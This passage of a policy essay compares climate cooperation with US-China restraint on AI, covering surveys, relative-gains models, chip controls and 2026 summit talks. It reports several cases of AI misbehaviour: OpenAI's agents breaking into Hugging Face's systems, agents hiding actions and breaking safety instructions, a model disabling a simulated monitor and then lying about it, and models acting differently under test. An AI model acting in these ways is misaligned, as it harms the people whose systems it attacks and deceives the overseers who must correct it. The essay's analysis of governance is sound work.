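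Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested whether people are more likely to support a carbon tax if other countries adopt one too. They surveyed 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain, and told a random half that other major economies would join. Support was 53% when the country acted alone and 59% when it acted with others. Among respondents who read that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage, foreign participation made almost no difference to support.

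They also asked people in those three countries and the United States to choose between pairs of climate plans. Household cost affected support far more than how much other countries contributed. When a plan's monthly cost rose from $53 to $213 for an American household, or the equivalent elsewhere, support fell by 17 percentage points. The most expensive plans lost 25 points when other countries paid very little and 21 points when they paid a lot, a difference of only 4 points.

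Respondents also preferred plans that cost other countries less. Someone who wanted to free ride, or wanted their country to gain on its competitors, would prefer foreigners to pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sorry for foreign households, or feared pressure to pay as much themselves. But the experiment referred to "other major economies", which include friends as well as rivals, and did not name China.

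Few surveys have mentioned China when asking whether a country should wait for others to act. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, summarised by Tingley and Tomz, about 80% of those with an opinion wanted the United States to cut its emissions regardless of what other countries did. Another 9% wanted cuts only if developing countries such as China, India and Brazil also made them, which was roughly the Senate's condition before Kyoto.

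Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States for *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. Telling them that other countries were failing to cut emissions did not reduce their support for the agreement. *Domestic provision of global public goods* describes later experiments in the same two countries, in which cuts abroad increased support for action at home. People's support for raising their own country's emissions in response to an increase abroad depended partly on which country was responsible.

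Pledges to act on climate change only if other countries do seem to persuade few people abroad. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran experiments in ten large emitters and found that only unconditional pledges increased support in other countries for stronger climate policy.

The experiments suggest that foreign action raises support modestly and foreign inaction lowers it little, though a few percentage points can decide a close vote. None of these surveys included a question on whether people would accept a climate deal that helped their own country but helped China more, so they provide evidence about free riding but very little about relative gains.

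### If the main obstacle was domestic

If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, competitiveness was partly an argument that threatened industries used because it worked. American power stations do not compete with Chinese ones, yet electric utilities were prominent in the Global Climate Coalition, which demanded that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. A Chinese limit on emissions would have helped American steelmakers, which did have foreign competitors, but not a utility that had to close its coal plants. American industry could also accept China's advantages when it expected to profit, as its support for the Kigali Amendment showed.

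But lobbyists could use China's exemption as an argument only because many senators and voters already thought it unfair, so domestic opposition and suspicion of China probably strengthened each other. The speeches and votes don't show how much each contributed.

Domestic opposition also makes climate change a weaker test of rivalry between states than it appears. If 40 US senators reject any limit on coal because it would eliminate mining jobs in their states, a treaty with such a limit fails whether or not anyone fears competition from China, since 34 votes are enough to defeat it. Its defeat would not show whether that fear would have been enough to defeat the treaty if no mining jobs had been at risk.

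## How the danger from AI differs from the danger from climate change

Climate change is slow and harms countries unequally, and scientists took decades to trace it to its cause. If those features helped stop rivals from accepting costly limits, rivals might accept such limits for a danger that lacks them. Whether AI is such a danger depends on the harm in question.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the risks from AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which no one controls the AI systems and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The table combines the review's findings with those of a UN panel of 40 scientists, quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and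 governance dilemmas of AI*.

| Harm | Evidence so far | Who suffers most | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks | Documented | The people criminals target, often women and children in the case of deepfakes | The user, who may be hard to trace |
| Accidents, such as false information and harmful advice | Documented, including deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs | Users and those who depend on them | Usually the developer or the business using the system |
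| Job losses | No effect on overall employment yet, but signs of weaker demand for young workers in some occupations | People starting out in those occupations | Many employers, so the effect shows up only in statistics |
| Loss of control | Has not happened | Possibly everyone | No case to examine |

### Months instead of decades

Warming takes decades and has still outpaced the climate talks, and AI changes much faster. A UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, which was quick for a treaty. At the panel's estimated rate, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle would grow by a factor of about 11 to 64 in that time.

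Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Their review shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. It covered research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control. In July 2026, five months after the review came out, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

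The speed of the danger from AI also has an advantage. Most climate damage will fall on people who are now too young to vote, but a politician who expects an AI catastrophe within several years expects to be alive when it happens. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Resources* by an energy policy researcher, treats this as the main difference between the two dangers. Speed therefore makes leaders more likely to want restraint than they are with climate change, but less likely to agree on it in time. When restraint needs a treaty, the lack of time probably matters more than the stronger motive.

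Loss of control could also be slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand control to AI systems. This handover could take years without ever causing alarm, much like warming.

### Tracing the harm

Harm from AI can be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. Climate scientists needed decades to separate human influence from natural variation, and nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station's emissions. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators soon knew which company's agents were responsible, and OpenAI published a technical report in August.

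The cause of the incident is less certain. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. People stopped the incident, so it falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

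Some AI models can detect when developers are testing them and then behave differently, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because measuring carbon dioxide doesn't change how it behaves.

When a harm is easier to trace to its source, restraint is more likely after it happens, because regulators know which company to question. Traceability helps much less with a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because people can agree on who caused a small incident and still disagree about whether it is a sign of a large one to come.

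### No known threshold

In the laboratory games, groups usually avoided disaster when they knew the exact threshold for it, and cooperation often collapsed when they didn't. Climate change has many separate thresholds at different temperatures, as a climate campaigner points out in *Notes from the other existential risk*. But governments can at least measure warming, and they have agreed on temperature goals. Bengio and colleagues found no agreement on which AI abilities, at what level, would let a system escape control. These abilities may also combine in ways researchers don't yet understand.

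Some regulators use computing power as a proxy for danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, describes rules or drafts in South Korea, China and the United States that single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. Like the 2°C goal, this threshold gives governments a shared number but doesn't mark where danger begins. It is also less stable than the 2°C goal, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing power.

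Governments must also consider whether an AI disaster is possible at all. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, players facing a loss ten times as large can cooperate despite ten times as much uncertainty about the threshold. But if they see only a 10% chance that the larger disaster is real, their expected loss is no larger, and the size of the disaster no longer helps them cooperate. An enormous danger that governments consider unlikely may therefore produce no more cooperation than a moderate one they are sure of. The threshold for an AI disaster also looks more uncertain than the threshold for climate change, so restraint on AI is less likely.

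### What people could undo

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions does not quickly cool the planet. But a government that regrets a decade of burning coal can still prevent the warming that another decade of it would cause. Many AI harms are easier to stop, since a developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot in a day. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from loss that would be impossible to reverse. In the second case, people might survive but never regain control.

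The prospect of permanent harm should encourage caution. In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, but they still postponed it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on AI, notes that it is still unclear whether this precautionary principle requires states to act or only justifies action.

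The possibility of a permanent advantage also weakens the threats that might hold an agreement together. A country that cheats on emissions this year can expect others to retaliate next year. But the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) may have only one round. If the first state to build such a system gains a permanent advantage, its rivals will have no later chance to punish it. States that distrust each other are therefore less likely to show restraint on AI than on climate.

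### Who expects to suffer

Fear of a shared disaster pushes a strongly competitive state towards a deal only if the state expects to lose nearly as much as its rival. In the climate estimates that Sunstein used, China's loss as a share of output is just under half that of the United States. A Chinese government that cared as much about the gap between the two countries as about its own losses would therefore have had no reason to fear the disaster.

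Losing control of AI might be disastrous for everyone. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a race that "all humanity could lose". If both states expect to lose everything, neither can hope to come out ahead. In the earlier example with equal losses, even a very competitive state signed an agreement when the risk was small. Equal exposure makes restraint more likely than in the climate case and is probably the most hopeful difference between the two dangers.

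The danger of losing control of AI encourages restraint only if governments believe that the winner of the race would lose control too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, winning the race is worth 4 and losing control is worth 0. If its rival holds back, a state expects 4(1 − *q*) from racing, where *q* is the probability it assigns to losing control, so it races if *q* is below 25%. If winning is worth 10, it races if *q* is below 70%. If the rival is already racing, holding back protects a state much less, because the rival's system could escape too.

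Some people see the danger from AI as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes that China will not attack to stop America from winning and that Washington will care enough about safety to slow down once it is ahead.

The other AI harms are as unequal as climate damage. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill warns in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* that AI may displace workers in countries without strong institutions and skills while the benefits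 go elsewhere. Talks about those harms could easily repeat the climate dispute between rich and poor countries.

### How likely is loss of control?

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% of whom saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. All of these forecasts predate today's systems, and nobody can check them against past cases the way climate scientists check their models against measured temperatures.

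Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy it. Worried researchers can point to an experiment in which a model, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. Sceptics reply that models in such experiments usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that monitoring will keep working.

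The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to work. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger outright, but it does not show how likely the danger is.

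The UN's AI panel includes a finding only if it has broad scientific support. Its co-chair Maria Ressa summed up one conclusion as "control is not guaranteed", which people can accept whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Climate negotiators, by contrast, now have a finding that human influence on the climate is "unequivocal". Disagreement about the size of the AI risk makes restraint less likely, because governments can choose the forecast that suits them.

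### Doubt and exaggeration

Critics who accuse an AI company of manufacturing doubt, as oil companies have been accused of doing, would need evidence that it privately believed in the danger and paid to make others doubt it. Someone who honestly thinks the risk is small isn't doing that. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures don't rule out hidden misconduct in the industry, since the most damaging oil company papers took decades to come out.

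Critics have also accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful and to encourage strict rules that could keep out smaller competitors. These motives are possible, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement work outside the industry.

The charge of exaggeration has more support when it concerns China. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the AI race, as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, though some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. The Global Climate Coalition also warned about competitors that faced no limits, and an AI company can use that argument without disputing the danger. But China's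 public behaviour is limited evidence of its plans, and Rendall and colleagues are themselves arguing against a race.

### Is climate change a useful comparison?

The Resources article calls AI "climate change on steroids" and borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of ruin justifies strong policy. This is a good reason to act, but governments have had the same reason to act on climate change for decades.

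*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds both warnings and models in environmental treaties, but cautions that AI involves more diverse actors. The campaigner's essay argues the opposite, that only a handful of companies matter in AI, while climate change involves billions of emitters. Both can be right, because few companies can train the most advanced systems but almost anyone can misuse an open model. Climate change is therefore a closer comparison for misuse than for loss of control.

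In his post, act65 rejects the comparison between AI and climate change because he expects climate cooperation to become easier as the damage becomes visible, whereas an AI developer's lead grows and its safety failures stay hidden. He is too hopeful about the climate. The United States and China have not accepted costly limits despite three decades of growing damage, and cheap solar panels explain much of the recent progress. He also wrote a year before the Hugging Face breach, which showed that a safety failure can become very public.

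A public failure may still change little. The campaigner notes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action on the scale of the problem, and expects people to move on from the Hugging Face breach too. The essay also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents were concerned about job losses and 27% about rogue AI. Politicians who follow those concerns will start with jobs, which they can protect or replace without a rival's cooperation.

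## How the cost of restraint in AI differs from the cost of cutting emissions

A country that cuts its emissions gives up money and some of its heavy industry, while one that slows its AI development may also give up military strength and an early lead in a technology that could transform its economy. Fear of a rival's gain should therefore matter more in AI than in climate policy. But far fewer states and companies would have to agree to a limit on AI, and a country that slows down alone may gain more safety than one that cuts emissions alone.

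### What a state gives up

Suppose a state loses 4 by accepting a limit, but the limit reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 10 to each side, so the state gains 6 overall. If the limit is on steel emissions, the rival might also pick up orders worth 1, for a total gain of 11. If the limit is on AI, the rival might also gain the 4 in power that the state loses, for a total gain of 14. A state that ignores its rival's gains accepts both limits. With *k* = 1, Grieco's formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap between the rival's gain and its own. The steel limit is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 and the AI limit 6 − 8 = −2, so a state this competitive accepts only the steel limit.

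American senators argued against Kyoto mainly by citing American jobs. Leaders more openly describe AI as a contest. "Whoever wins SI wins," Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, as saying that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump raised ordinary economic costs too, saying he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they were going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

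American limits on chip exports are better evidence than speeches because they cost Nvidia, an American company, revenue from advanced chips it could otherwise sell in China. A government that cared only about that revenue would allow the sales, but the United States has not given up all of it. Trump wants to sell China only "older chips", and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Washington may also fear attacks by Chinese AI systems, which would harm the United States directly rather than by helping a rival gain.

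The value of a lead in AI is uncertain, although governments are acting as if it matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. In Powell's model, relative gains matter when a state can turn them into force, so a lead of a few months might matter a great deal or hardly at all.

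Domestic politics may favour restraint in AI more than it favoured cutting emissions. Coal towns stood to lose from a limit on emissions, so their senators voted against it. Many towns near planned data centres would welcome a limit on building them, and KJZZ reports that voters from both parties showed their opposition to the centres in the November midterm elections. But those voters object mostly to noise and pollution, so a developer could satisfy them by building somewhere else, which would not slow AI.

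### Few countries and few suppliers

Trump says that the United States leads in AI, that China is second and that no other country is close. If so, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the leading AI systems. Free riding is a smaller problem with only two parties.

The supply of AI hardware depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Dozens of countries can mine their own coal, so no comparable group of suppliers controls it. Governments that controlled the chip supply could limit how many advanced chips any country gets, though China is working hard to make its own.

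A state that restrains its AI development alone may also protect itself. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one does is 19%. If the Americans stop, it falls to 10%, so one country has removed nearly half of the danger. By contrast, the United States could cut the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions by only about 13% by ending all its own.

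This benefit depends on how China responds. Its developers might test their systems less carefully if they saw a chance to take the lead, and if their own risk rose to 19%, the American sacrifice would achieve nothing. The calculation also leaves out what China could do with its lead.

### If development moves abroad

The AI counterpart of carbon leakage is dangerous development that continues elsewhere after one country slows down. How much delay the slowdown achieves depends on how far behind the other countries are. In an essay quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap for open models is probably similar.

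Suppose American companies would develop a dangerous ability in January 2028 and Chinese companies nine months later. If the Americans wait six months, the ability arrives six months later, with no leakage. If they wait 24 months, Chinese companies develop it first, in October 2028, so it arrives only nine months later. The other 15 months of waiting produce no delay, a leakage rate of about 63%.

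Amodei thinks slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But by his own estimate of the gap with China, the United States can't gain that much time alone. He therefore wants democracies to make their lead as large as possible to give them "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This makes restraint at home depend on holding China back.

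Leakage could be smaller if Chinese companies learn from American models. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If the American model comes out a year late, the Chinese model trained on it may be late too. This delay would be negative leakage, like the spread of cleaner equipment abroad after a carbon price. Amodei wants to stop unauthorised distillation, which would protect the American lead but also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress.

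Data centres can move as well. At his November press conference, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad, and threatened penalties. He wanted to keep the growing industry at home, but the same rule could stop companies from moving overseas to escape a limit on AI.

### Checking a limit on training

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, China resisted outside checks on its emissions figures, though they contained few military secrets. Checks on AI would have to be much more intrusive, because satellites can find large data centres and officials can count chips, but neither method shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

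Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who can see whether a company follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and practices. The method could work well inside one country, but between rival states, an inspector who understood a laboratory well enough to confirm it was obeying a limit might also learn how to copy its work.

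A limit also needs a measure that both sides accept. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own progress on it. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but a good score does not show whether a model would break into a computer network. In June Trump ordered agencies to develop a separate test, a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough for a voluntary government review, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Because that process is classified, China can't read it and so can't agree to a limit based on it.

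Even honest developers may not know when they are about to break a limit. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, made this point at a forum in Hong Kong (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). A power company can calculate its emissions from the coal it plans to burn, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

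Checks on AI would also have to be much more frequent. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report every two years. On that schedule, a government could secretly train AI for two years before anyone read its report, which is twice the largest lead in Amodei's estimate.

### The right to catch up

Developing countries argued at Kyoto that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should act first. China can't make quite the same argument about AI, because American companies have not used up a limited resource like the atmosphere's capacity for carbon dioxide. But it can argue that a limit on AI development would preserve the current leader's advantage, much as equal percentage cuts in emissions would have favoured countries that industrialised early.

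Chinese officials and state media have made a similar argument. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the state-backed Global Times accused him of trying to "curb China's AI development" and protect an American monopoly. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount". As with emissions, the argument is convenient for China, but it is also partly true, because Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

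Which country gains from a limit would depend on the limit's form. If China is nine months behind and both countries stop at a fixed level of ability, Chinese developers reach that level nine months after the Americans, and the American lead disappears. If both countries instead wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next, the lead should survive. China should therefore prefer a cap on ability, and the United States a limit on speed. OpenAI's plan is closer to a cap, since developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, while Amodei wants a limit on speed.

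The two countries may agree more easily on what to forbid. Gao would restrict systems that can go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei most fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. These descriptions overlap, and neither covers the chatbots and coding tools that earn companies money today, so banning such systems would cost both countries less than a general slowdown.

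### Why chip controls differ from the ozone trade ban

A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the treaty, but China would remain under American chip controls even if it adopted strict limits on AI. The controls therefore give it no reason to adopt such limits.

Chip controls hurt American sellers, who have lobbied against them, whereas the ozone ban protected members' own manufacturers. Trump noted the drawback of the controls when he said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." The longer the controls last, the more chips China may make for itself, and the less effective a future threat to cut off supplies would be.

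In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Partners do not have to limit AI to join. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the nine. A Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", though the State Department had said when it launched the partnership that it was not meant to isolate any country.

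Governments could copy the design of the ozone treaty by offering advanced chips to any country that accepts limits and inspection. This would reward China for restraint, and it would be easier to enforce than a similar rule for carbon because advanced chips have few suppliers. But the United States would have to trust the inspections enough to sell its main rival the equipment it most wants to withhold. It would also have to accept limits itself, since China is unlikely to sign a treaty that binds only the countries buying chips.

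### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The Chinese and American governments have both acknowledged dangers from AI, though not consistently. In September China's minister of state security described six main risks, including a threat to the political regime. At about the same time a foreign ministry spokesman answered American calls to slow down by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not explicitly refuse to slow down, but Rao (2026) reported his reply as a refusal in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Trump called the fear of AI taking over "a hoax" in September, but by November he was saying that super intelligence "may be too super".

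Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text called it AI. Neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report.

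On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would adopt "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

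Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement after the talks. In Bessent's account, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves each government to decide what counts as major.

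| Date in 2026 | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Beijing answers the calls to slow down with a warning about fear-mongering | No restraint |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Talk |
| 10 November | Bessent describes plans to exchange testing methods | Talk |
| 19 November | The leaders reportedly agree to keep people involved in military decisions | Easy promise at most |
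| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" without details | Talk |

The military understanding could become a restraint that requires giving up a military advantage. An analyst told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy, and a commander who has to wait for human approval loses some of that speed. But the understanding would need a written rule and some way of checking that the rule is followed. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, so part of the November promise was not new. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, it is weak evidence on whether fear of a shared danger can outweigh competition.

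The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick explanation would help both countries without weakening either's competitive position in AI. But the channel was not operating by mid-November, and its status was still unclear in early December. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, urged the two governments to agree on definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

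Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him willing to talk. If he is right, American interest in guardrails could fade as China catches up.

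### Companies that slowed down

Some companies have gone further than either government in accepting restraint, but competitiveness concerns affect them too. Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported at the time.

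In June Anthropic asked AI developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer, after their AI agents attacked other organisations' computer systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. These pauses are weak evidence that a shared danger motivates restraint, because a company whose product has just broken into someone else's network has its own reasons to stop and fix it.

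Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and Altman said that slowing down would be worth the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Agreeing did not itself put their companies at a disadvantage, but later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it afterwards said came "at a real competitive cost". It also said it had been making such decisions without knowing whether other companies were following similar standards.

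Anthropic's delay in November is the best example of a company accepting a disadvantage that a rival did not. It put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models. No safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, an aggregator that is hostile to Amodei's proposals. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

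Anthropic's delay probably counts as costly restraint on a small scale, because the company expected to lose ground and delayed without a promise from anyone else. But the expected loss is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company also benefited by using the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Its share price rose by about 8% on the morning it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not expect a serious loss, although share prices move for many reasons.

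Anthropic's main rivals are also American, and its delay was short compared with the estimated American lead over China. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic will let Google gain on it somewhat, but not that it would let China take the lead. On the day he disclosed the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which still rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

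He also wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted the rule for itself, but with a 14-day wait.
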